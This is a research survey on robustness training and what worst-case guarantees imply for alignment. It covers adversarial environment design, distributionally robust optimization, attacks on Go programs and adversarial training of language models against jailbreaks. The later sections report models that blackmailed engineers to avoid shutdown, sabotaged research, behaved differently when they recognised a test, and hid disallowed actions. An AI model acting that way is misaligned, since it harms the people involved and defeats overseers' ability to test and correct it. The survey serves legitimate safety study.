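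Longer training only partly made up for the lack of an adversary. With cheese on a dish and an α of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing mice that pursued the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long per step, so domain randomization had used almost four times the computing time.

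Along with the share of separating mazes, the mouse's input affected robustness. It listed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the team listed each once, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at low α. This fits Brown and Young's finding that more noticeable features have more influence on which goal an agent learns. Making the dish prominent had little effect on how well the adversary found separating mazes or how well the regret-based methods performed.

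### Better scores and the mazes they miss

Several later methods score mazes differently. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) discusses a score called learnability, which is p(1 − p) for an agent that solves a maze with probability p. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and it can be computed without knowing the best policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to select environments.

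Learnability seems risky as a defence against goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese elsewhere, so its success rate p is 0 and the maze's learnability score is also 0. The adversary would therefore discard a separating maze as if it were impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied learnability in this context.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds a key and a locked door to a standard maze task. Only a small share of random mazes require the key, and common regret estimates are poor at finding these mazes because they favour ones the agent already solves often. The paper's own estimate is high when an attempt goes worse than the agent's value estimates predicted. That might work for a mouse that expects a reward in the corner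 and doesn't get one. But to avoid impossible mazes, the method scores any maze the agent has never solved as zero, which again excludes separating mazes in which the mouse always fails. *TRACED* (2025) instead adds the error in predicting state transitions to an existing regret estimate.

Mead and colleagues also trained a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it. On grids of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 cells, this method clearly outperformed methods that select from random mazes, few of which are useful for training at that size. Training took about four times as long.

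Even with exact regret, training may not reach an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues gave the first proof of convergence for this kind of training, but it covers only a fixed, finite collection of mazes, while their practical version keeps replacing mazes. The proof also guarantees only a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes to the network cannot noticeably improve. Such a policy can still have high regret, so it may not satisfy the second theorem's premise. In one benchmark where exact regret was available, their method did much better than others on the hardest solvable mazes.

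### Regret that no policy can remove

The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see everything relevant. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can then stagnate. Suppose some mazes are T-shaped, with a goal hidden in one arm. Choosing the correct arm earns 1 and choosing the wrong one earns −1. An agent that has to guess earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1, and training cannot reduce it. In ordinary mazes, where the agent could learn to find the goal, regret is at most 0.9. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent stops improving at the ordinary ones.

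Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem for partly hidden environments reflects this problem. Its bound adds to ε the difference between the smallest achievable maximum regret and the smallest achievable mean regret in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve perfectly, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so the bound allows complete failure in all of them.

In another test, Beukman and colleagues had an agent try to pick the one correct lever out of 64. In some rounds the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess for ten times the stakes. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7, while the worst choice in a visible round has a regret of only 2. Prioritized level replay therefore trained the agent almost entirely on guessing rounds, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer.

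Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains against the highest-regret environments. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in situations that can arise in those environments and reruns the adversary on environments the agent can tell apart from them. With ReMiDi, the agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and they acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that imprecise regret estimates make it less severe, so better estimates could make it more common.

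### How close this comes to a worst-case guarantee

A policy with a maximum regret of ε over every maze would meet the kind of worst-case condition that necessity theorems assume. No experiment has established such a bound, even for the 13-by-13 grid. Each cell apart from the mouse's and the cheese's can be open or a wall, so there are about 5 × 10⁵⁴ possible mazes, and a training run samples a few million. Whether an agent meets the condition depends on how well the adversary searches and how well the agent generalizes.

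Even perfect success would satisfy the hypothesis only for this family of mazes. Reaching the cheese is a goal of depth 1, so the goal theorem would imply almost nothing about the mouse's world model. The causal theorem requires success under interventions on all the variables, but the generator changes only walls and positions, not the effects of the mouse's moves. But to have low regret in every maze, the mouse must respond to the position of the cheese.

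The features that the adversary can change therefore limit what the method can achieve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, the mouse learned the true goal even at α = 0, but the designers had to make the cheese's position adjustable. If the cheese is the only yellow object in every maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the yellow object" always have the same regret, and no adversary can distinguish them.

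Language models may widen the range of training environments. In *COvolve* (2026), they generate both the environments and the policies in a zero-sum game. The environments could then include situations that no designer listed in advance, though a model may still fail to generate the ones that matter.

A wider range also makes it harder to ensure that the reward is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is correct in all separating mazes, but suppose a programming error in one maze in a million rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. Domain randomization would give that maze almost no weight. A mouse that goes to the cheese has high measured regret there, so a regret-based adversary that found the maze would select it repeatedly and train the mouse to go to the corner in it. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations, and this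 method is designed to give those situations more influence.

Developers must also be able to create separating situations before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may be needed where this is impossible, and they cite work on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

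## Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimization

An adversary can also alter the data a system trains on, rather than the environment it acts in. Methods that train against such changes share one form. They choose a network's parameters θ to minimize its largest mean loss over a set 𝒬 of allowed distributions:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ)].

In ordinary training, 𝒬 contains only the training distribution. If 𝒬 contained every possible distribution, the maximum would be the loss on the worst case, because a distribution can put all its weight on that case. Practical methods lie between these extremes, and their main choices for 𝒬 are the distributions produced by slightly changing inputs, reweighting existing examples, or mixing named groups.

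In adversarial training, an algorithm usually searches a set of small allowed changes to each example, such as slight shifts in the brightness of each pixel, for the one that raises the loss most. The network then trains on the changed example. The set 𝒬 contains every distribution that results from moving each example by an allowed amount. The method takes the worst case for each example but still averages over examples. If allowed changes can make a network misclassify just 1% of images, its error rate under attack is only 1%.

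### Giving the worst cases more weight

Distributionally robust optimization often reweights the training examples without changing them. A common version minimizes the mean loss over the worst fraction α of examples. This is the same as letting an adversary multiply the weight of any example by up to 1/α.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of cases, with a loss of 1, and has a loss of 0 on the rest. The mean loss over all cases is 0.01. The worst 5% of cases include all the failures, which make up a fifth of that group, so the mean loss over the group is 0.2. The mean loss over the worst 1% is 1.

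This criterion limits regret in rare situations more tightly than the ordinary mean does. If the mean regret over the worst fraction α is at most ε, then regret in a situation of probability p, with p below α, is at most

εα/p.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.01, regret is at most 0.1 in a situation that has a probability of one in a thousand, whereas a mean regret of 0.01 would allow total failure there. For a situation with a probability of one in a million, the bound is 100, which places no limit on regret. Situations outside the support never count, because their weight of zero is still zero after multiplying by 1/α.

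Making α very small causes other problems. If 1% of the labels in a data set are wrong, the mislabelled examples are the worst 1% for a network that gets everything else right, and training then concentrates on reproducing the errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that very broad sets of distributions can make models too pessimistic, because the models prepare for implausible ones.

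When the loss can only be 0 or 1, this kind of reweighting doesn't change which network is best. If a network fails on a share p of cases, its mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases is p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α. The network with the fewest failures therefore has the lowest score on both this measure and the ordinary average, wherever its failures fall. Networks train on smoother losses, so reweighting can still affect what they learn, but a designer who cares about particular failures has to specify which ones.

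### Named groups

Group-robust training divides the data into groups and minimizes the mean loss of whichever group has the highest. Here the set 𝒬 contains every mixture of the groups, but training only needs to consider the individual groups, because no mixture can have a higher mean loss than its worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this method on three data sets with misleading regularities. One of them, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training examples are waterbirds on land, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose just 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy. Another data set tests whether networks can classify the hair colour of celebrities when blond men are rare. The third tests whether they can tell if one sentence contradicts another when words like "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction.

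With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, so the loss was close to zero under any weighting and the adversary could barely increase it. Regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, changed this. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group.

| Data | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
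| Birds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour | Strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour | Stopping early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences | Stopping early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The bird data are a partial exception, since group-robust training helped there even with standard regularization. When strong regularization prevented a perfect fit, ordinary training gave poor accuracy on the smallest groups, while group-robust training kept it high. But a low worst-group loss in training does not guarantee one on new data. Even with strong regularization, accuracy on the smallest bird group was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 for the largest group.

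Last-layer retraining, a remedy that needs less compute, has since become popular. It trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits only the final layer on held-out data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute its success mainly to a better balance of groups in the held-out data. When those data had the same imbalance as the training set, retraining the last layer did not improve on ordinary training.

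Group-robust training remains competitive. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it generally corrected networks more than last-layer retraining on balanced data, probably because it can adjust all the parameters. The gain may be limited when a group has too few examples to represent it. Group-robust training can also help very large models. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), the standard version lowered losses in a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a refined way of setting the group weights lowered them by a further 34% on average.

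### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its Go games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, although amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary led KataGo to misjudge the safety of large circular groups of stones. KataGo lost these games even though Go should be a favourable setting for worst-case success, since the best programs play far better than humans on average and an opponent can only make legal moves.

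Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions that exhibit the weakness. The second alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer trained from scratch.

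They then trained new attackers against each defended program. A program's strength depends partly on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits. KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | New attack without circular groups | 512 | 91% |
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | Retrained circular attack | 4,096 | 65% |
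| Special starting positions, May 2024 | Retrained circular attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained circular attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attackers they were built for. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker, at 256 visits. It also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But small variations in the circular group, such as a different arrangement of the stones inside it, defeated it again. Humans find these variations equally easy to handle. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program.

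The defences also increased the computing power needed for attacks, and more search greatly reduced some attackers' success. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

The transformer failed too, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges, so those positions have almost no weight in its training.

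A later design, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), combines convolutional and transformer layers and recognizes circular patterns better, although Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as still vulnerable. KataGo's training run had moved to transformer models by September 2026, but the 2024 result gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. The eight-time champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that humans can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotically, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the 2024 experiments because it was a livestream remark, not a measured result.

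### Language models and unfamiliar kinds of input

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests even when someone disguises them. Whether this protection extends to new disguises seems to depend on how closely they resemble those in training.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained text classifiers with up to 11.6 billion weights against changes at the end of the input. The classifiers also became robust to a weaker attack of the same type. The larger ones kept most of their robustness when the change came slightly before the end, but none did so reliably when it came at the start. For a fixed model size, if the defender doubled the computing power used for defence, an attacker could keep up by less than doubling their own. Attacking larger models took more computing power, so the balance might eventually favour the defender.

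Smaller text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a classifier trained against a single kind of altered text message came within 2.3 percentage points of a fully trained classifier on five similar alterations. The gap was 4.0 points on an alteration with a different structure and 19.8 points on one that affected how the characters were encoded.

More varied training attacks can improve robustness. *CHASE* (2026) kept the model and training procedure the same and changed only the source of the attacks. Training on one family of attacks reduced attack success by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for a more varied set discovered by reinforcement learning. The difference was largest for attacks least like the single family.

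Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute such failures to two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst change to a given prompt, or the training prompts may not represent the ones people write. Earlier methods mainly addressed the first. One of them reduced the success rate of four kinds of attack on an 8-billion-parameter model to 13% or less, but a fifth kind still succeeded for 88% of harmful requests.

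Hu and colleagues used another language model to generate more varied training prompts, then searched for the worst small change to each. They counted a request as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded. The failure rate was 36%, compared with 77% to 94% for earlier methods. In a larger model, with 14 billion weights, it was 18%, compared with 75% to 93%. Using the varied prompts without the search gave the smaller model a failure rate of 88%, so both parts were necessary.

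This is good evidence that broader training data help, but weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar attacks, because the fifth attack used the same generation technique as the new training prompts. Training had in effect added that kind of input to the set. The training also lowered the smaller model's score on a test of harmless requests that can look harmful, from 66% to 46%, about the same as with most of the earlier methods.

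### The sets that the theorems need

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so it would count as perfectly robust by that measure without distinguishing one request from another. Adversarial training usually changes inputs in ways that leave the right answer the same. Necessity theorems require changes that alter the right answer, because only these force a system to keep track of what has changed. Developers have to supply that variety through the rest of the training data.

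| Method | Changes covered | Theorem for comparison | What the theorem needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on inputs | Small changes to each training input | Causal theorem | Interventions of any size, including ones that change the best decision |
| Worst-fraction training | More weight on existing cases, up to a limit | Goal theorem | Every goal up to a given depth, including goals absent from training |
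| Group-robust training | Mixtures of the named groups | Causal theorem | All mixtures of local interventions, with the agent told which applies |
| Group-robust training | Mean regret within each group | Average-case theorem | Low mean regret on diagnostic goals |

Minimax regret covers only environments that its adversary can produce, and sharpness-aware minimization covers only weight changes within a small radius.

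Group-robust training does not match the causal theorem, although both involve mixtures. The guessing game used to explain that theorem shows why. In the game, an experimenter forces a variable to 1 with a stated probability q, and the value of q at which the agent changes its guess reveals how often the variable is 1 naturally. Suppose the training groups are q = 0 and q = 1. An agent that guesses 0 in the first group and 1 in the second has no regret in either group or in any mixture of them. But each case in such a mixture is still described to the agent as "q = 0" or "q = 1", so the agent never has to guess when q is, for example, 0.4. It could change its guess anywhere between 0 and 1, and an observer learns only that the natural probability is at most one half.

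Groups are more useful for Nayebi's average-case theorem. Its diagnostic goals may be so rare in training that an agent can have low mean regret overall but high regret on these goals. If the designer makes them a group and no group's mean regret exceeds 0.01, their rarity no longer matters. With 400 tries and a margin of 0.25, the theorem then limits the mean error of the recovered world model to about 0.10. The group must cover the diagnostic goals evenly, and the low regret must also hold on new goals, which Sagawa and colleagues found hard to ensure for small groups.

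### Searching for the worst case and proving a bound

A necessity theorem needs an upper limit on regret, but searching for failures gives only a lower limit on the worst case, because the true maximum is at least as bad as anything found. Tseng and colleagues note that a successful attacker gives such a lower limit on how far a Go program can fall short. When an attacker fails, the search may simply have been poor. In their nine-round experiment, three attackers did badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, but the final attacker beat those versions even when those versions searched deeply.

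A certified bound covers every allowed change, including those nobody has tried. Suppose a classifier multiplies three inputs by 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If each input may change by at most 0.1, the total can fall by at most

0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35.

An input with a total of 0.5 is therefore safe from every allowed change. An input with a total of 0.3 is not safe, but a search that altered one part of it at a time would lower the total by at most 0.2 and find no failure.

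For a deep network, similar calculations can carry limits from one layer to the next. The limits often become loose, so the method may fail to certify a network that is robust. A certificate for one input also doesn't cover another. If a network has certificates for 95% of a test set, that figure is an average over inputs of the worst case over small changes to each input, which is the same combination that adversarial training uses.

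Named groups are few enough to check one by one, so they need no search and the uncertainty is statistical. If a classifier gets all 56 test examples from a group right, its true error rate in that group could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

Go also has certified results. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems in which a program proved whether a group of stones could survive. Such a proof must cover every reply by the opponent that could affect the outcome, but it can ignore the rest. Each proof settles only one problem, and Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so certifying that a program never misjudges whether a group can survive would require a proof that covers whole classes of positions at once.

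## Which conclusions about AI alignment survive on the training distribution alone

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Researchers in this field sometimes use necessity theorems, or similar reasoning, to infer an agent's internal structure from its success. Some hope to extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check whether plans are safe. Others expect capable agents to have a recognizable inner structure, or different systems to share concepts. One might also conclude that good behaviour in training will continue in deployment, and that an agent that understands the world will keep its intended goal. Low average regret in training supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

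### Checking plans with an extracted world model

Richens and colleagues themselves propose this use of the goal theorem. Many safety proposals need an accurate model of an agent's surroundings, for example to verify plans, explore safely or predict how people will respond. But agents trained without an explicit model may become capable in environments that nobody knows how to model, and overseers would then be unable to evaluate the agents' plans. The theorem suggests a solution, because a model can be extracted from any sufficiently capable agent, and a more capable agent yields a more accurate one. Extraction uses only the agent's choices, so it would work even if the developer kept the weights private.

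A safety check needs this model to be accurate about accidents. Suppose the extracted model gives some accident a probability of zero. The theorem's error bound still allows a true probability of about

2/((n − 1)(1 − δ)),

where n is the goal depth and δ is the largest regret. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is 2.2% for each step at which the accident can happen. A plan with 100 such steps could then end in an accident 89% of the time, although the model predicts none. To guarantee a risk below 1% for the same plan, the agent would have to handle every goal up to a depth of about 22,000.

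If regret is low only on average, Nayebi's theorem bounds only the model's mean error over the tested transitions. An overseer could still use the model to reject plans that will probably fail in ordinary ways, but not to confirm that a plan is free of rare accidents.

Even with a perfect model recovered from the agent's policy, an overseer could predict what a plan would do but might not learn why the agent chose it, because the agent need not plan with that model. The overseer would also need a definition of harm to judge the result.

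The best reply is that overseers don't need a guarantee for the whole environment. They could list the hazardous transitions, train the agent on goals that depend on them, and certify each transition with the method of Lu and colleagues. This seems promising when the hazards are known and the simulator is good, but it does not help with hazards nobody has listed.

### Why success can ignore what safety depends on

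Suppose a maintenance command works 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise erases all of a company's customer records. Learning about this failure would raise a coding agent's success rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. But if agents that haven't learned about it use the command in 10 million tasks, they will erase a company's records about 100 times.

The usual way of scoring tasks widens this gap. If rewards run from 0 to 1, erasing the records lowers the agent's score no more than leaving a small bug that makes the task fail. Suppose the company would accept 100,000 ordinary failures to avoid one erasure. By the company's values, the expected harm from each use of the command is 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1, which is as bad as failing the task every time, yet the training score would be almost perfect.

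Assuming δ = 0.1, the goal theorem implies that the agent knows this probability to within a tenth of its value only if the agent can handle goals with about 22 million sub-goals. If nobody can restore the records, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

Lu and colleagues connect such gaps to the "big world hypothesis", under which we shouldn't expect an agent's model to be equally accurate everywhere. In a large environment, success over long periods may depend on a few bottleneck transitions, such as passing through the only door between two rooms. The agent then needs accurate knowledge of only those transitions, and the transitions that matter most for safety may not be among them.

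The asymmetry is weaker for hazards that often ruin ordinary tasks. A robot that has to cross a room with a pit in every episode will learn to avoid the pit. But it only has to learn that the edge is a bad place to go, not what happens to someone who falls in. As it gets better at avoiding the pit, it collects less data about the pit.

Developers can make rare accidents common in a simulator and penalize them heavily. If the faulty command fails in one out of ten simulated uses, an agent can learn about the failure quickly. Heavy penalties alone would help less, because a million uses at the real failure rate would produce only about ten failures.

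### World model, search and values

The agent-like structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. It comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents. The structure usually means a world model, a search process that uses the model's predictions to compare plans, and a representation of values that ranks the outcomes. Some researchers hope to prove that any system that reliably steers the world from bad states to good ones must have all three. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, would then know what to look for, and might be able to inspect a system's values separately from its beliefs.

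The theorems discussed so far establish at most the first part. The goal theorem shows that a policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent searches through plans. The general version of the internal model principle concerns a controller that already keeps the system in good states, so it does not explain how the system gets there from bad ones.

An agent can also plan without ever forming a separate model of its overall beliefs. Suppose it starts with a tentative plan and repeatedly samples new batches of possible world models. For each batch, it scores the models by how well they fit its observations, then adjusts the plan a little in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models with better scores. The agent should end up with the same plan as one that first works out its beliefs and then plans, but its memory never contains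 a model that represents those beliefs. This method will usually need more computation, so a theorem that rules it out would probably have to assume that the agent is efficient as well as successful.

The case for search is weaker still if the agent only has to succeed on average. If an agent can meet any of 30 situations at each of ten steps, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences, too many for a network with a billion weights to store a separate answer to each. But if 10,000 sequences make up 99% of training, a table with 10,000 entries can keep mean regret to at most 0.01. How strongly training favors computing answers over storing them therefore depends on how evenly it covers the possible sequences.

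Today's large models train on very varied data, which makes it implausible that they are pure lookup tables. Richens and colleagues also cite studies that found signs of planning inside agents trained without an explicit model. These are good reasons to look for search in capable systems, but not to assume that it will be there or be easy to separate from the rest of the system.

Values are even harder to infer from an agent's success, because many combinations of goals and world models fit the same behaviour. Suppose two agents will each pay up to 2 for shelter from possible rain. The first believes that the chance of rain is 0.2 and counts getting wet as a loss of 10, while the second believes that the chance is 0.4 and counts it as a loss of 5. They behave differently only when something else changes. For example, if both learn that the chance of rain is 0.5, the first will pay up to 5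 and the second up to 2.5.

Someone who knew the agent's beliefs could work out its values from what it gives up. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar, inferring an agent's goal from its policy and a model of its environment. But Richens and colleagues point out that even when behaviour is optimal, an observer can fully determine the reward function only by seeing that behaviour in several environments. Training in a single environment does not provide this evidence.

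### Would different systems share concepts?

If capable systems came to share concepts with one another and with us, work on interpreting one system would help with the next. Nayebi's result on matching memories and Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents both give some reason to hope for this. Levine describes the work on natural latents as a first answer to whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express. A natural latent is, roughly, a quantity that explains what different parts of the data have in common and that an observer can recover from almost any of those parts. The temperature of a gas is an example, since a thermometer anywhere in the container gives about the same reading. If two models make the same predictions, then under suitable conditions their latents must translate into each other, at least approximately.

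Training two systems on similar data at best makes them agree on data of that kind. They could share concepts that explain common situations but represent rare hazards differently, or not at all. A hazard that appears once in the data is a particularly poor candidate for a natural latent, because an observer cannot recover it from the rest of the data.

Even networks that solve the same problem can differ in detail. Levine discusses networks trained to combine the elements of a group, which is a set of operations such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Mathematicians can break any finite group into basic components called irreducible representations. Each network computes the answer with some of these components, and which ones it uses depends on the random numbers used to start training. Someone who had decoded one network would probably recognize the general method in another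 but would have to identify its components again.

Levine also describes a theorem that forces such components to appear in certain networks. The theorem assumes that the network's output stays exactly the same when any element of the group shifts the input. This condition must also hold in every case, and a network trained on examples need not meet it.

Practical evidence also supports shared representation. According to Levine, researchers found that in several openly released chat models, a single direction in the internal activations controls whether the model refuses a request. They could predict refusals by measuring activity along this direction, and turn refusal on or off by adding or removing it. These models probably had similar training data, and refusals are common in such data. Of the conclusions considered here, shared representation may lose the least when limited to the training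 distribution, because interpretability can still be useful if it covers only common concepts. But the lack of a familiar direction for a concept doesn't show that the concept is unimportant.

### From training behaviour to deployment

Any developer who releases a model because it behaved well in tests relies to some extent on those tests to predict how it will behave in deployment. If the tests are independent samples from the deployment distribution, the inference is sound but limited. Ten thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, there could still be up to about 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

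Tests omit some of the most important situations. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean contexts in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers cannot safely test a system by giving it a real opportunity to do so. The plan Carlsmith sketches therefore starts by making systems follow instructions on safe inputs, and this good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous ones.

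Developers can simulate dangerous inputs, but a model may recognize the simulation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses a Claude Sonnet model that showed no misaligned behaviour in an evaluation but had recognized that it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, results from recognized tests, however many, put no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

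Interpretability offers a partial remedy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being in a test by changing its internal activations, which made the evaluation informative again. Nanda notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. Developers still have to think of the right situations to simulate.

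*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a more ambitious approach at the Alignment Research Center. Researchers there aim to calculate from a network's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for an example, and then to train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. Their guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, either in the whole network or in its parts. For example, they may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 inputs.

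The centre's researchers have a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. They have not yet extended such methods to models like those behind chatbots or to real-world inputs. Any probability of catastrophe estimated this way would also depend on the distribution of inputs, so someone would still have to decide how much weight to give dangerous inputs.

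### How alignment training carried over in 2026

Experiments at Anthropic show that alignment training can carry over surprisingly well, but not reliably. They measure models' behavior rather than the structure successful models must have, so they do not test the necessity theorems.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that this happened largely because the safety training of Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Where safety training gave too little guidance, the models seemed to fall back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about misbehaving AI.

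Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 received different kinds of additional training, then were tested for how often each one blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows the average over the three tests.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
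| Similar dilemmas in which the model also reasons about its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice. But it worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that was closely modelled on the tests, and the model trained on it did best on a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect without fixing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

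The quality of the answers made a large difference. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on the constitution persisted when Kutasov and colleagues gave a smaller model further reinforcement learning.

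Variety in the training environments also helped. The team added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to chats in which users made harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster during training.

These results suggest that good behaviour may still be likely in situations outside the support of the training distribution, even though training cannot guarantee it there. Kutasov and colleagues caution that a score of zero on their current tests does not guarantee safety, and that they cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action.

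Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less favourable, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions serious incidents in which Claude and other systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Both accounts can be true, since *Teaching Claude Why* highlights methods that generalized unusually well, but Lindsey's makes it harder to treat those successes as typical.

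Such problems are also becoming harder to find by reading what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely towards monitoring their activations and tracing the causes of misbehaviour.

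In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on documents that discussed a specification of the model's intended values, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed. As with the two internal models in the medical case, examples of good behaviour did not determine what the system would do elsewhere. Developers may be able to make use of this by choosing the earlier documents well, and Li and colleagues used the method to reduce misaligned behaviour substantially.

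### Knowing the intended goal and keeping it

The necessity theorems do not show that a capable agent will want what its developers want, even though it will probably understand what that is. The goal theorem takes the goal as an input, and the causal theorem assumes that the observer already knows the agent's utility function, so neither can establish which goal an agent will pursue when left to itself.

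If anything, the theorems suggest that world models are neutral between goals. Richens and colleagues observe that an accurate model is enough to find a good policy for any well-defined objective. The same model would serve an unintended goal equally well, just as the mouse that ignored the cheese was still good at finding its way to the corner. Levine uses a delivery drone to separate the need for a good goal from the need for an accurate model. The drone can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, but even with a friendly goal it is dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

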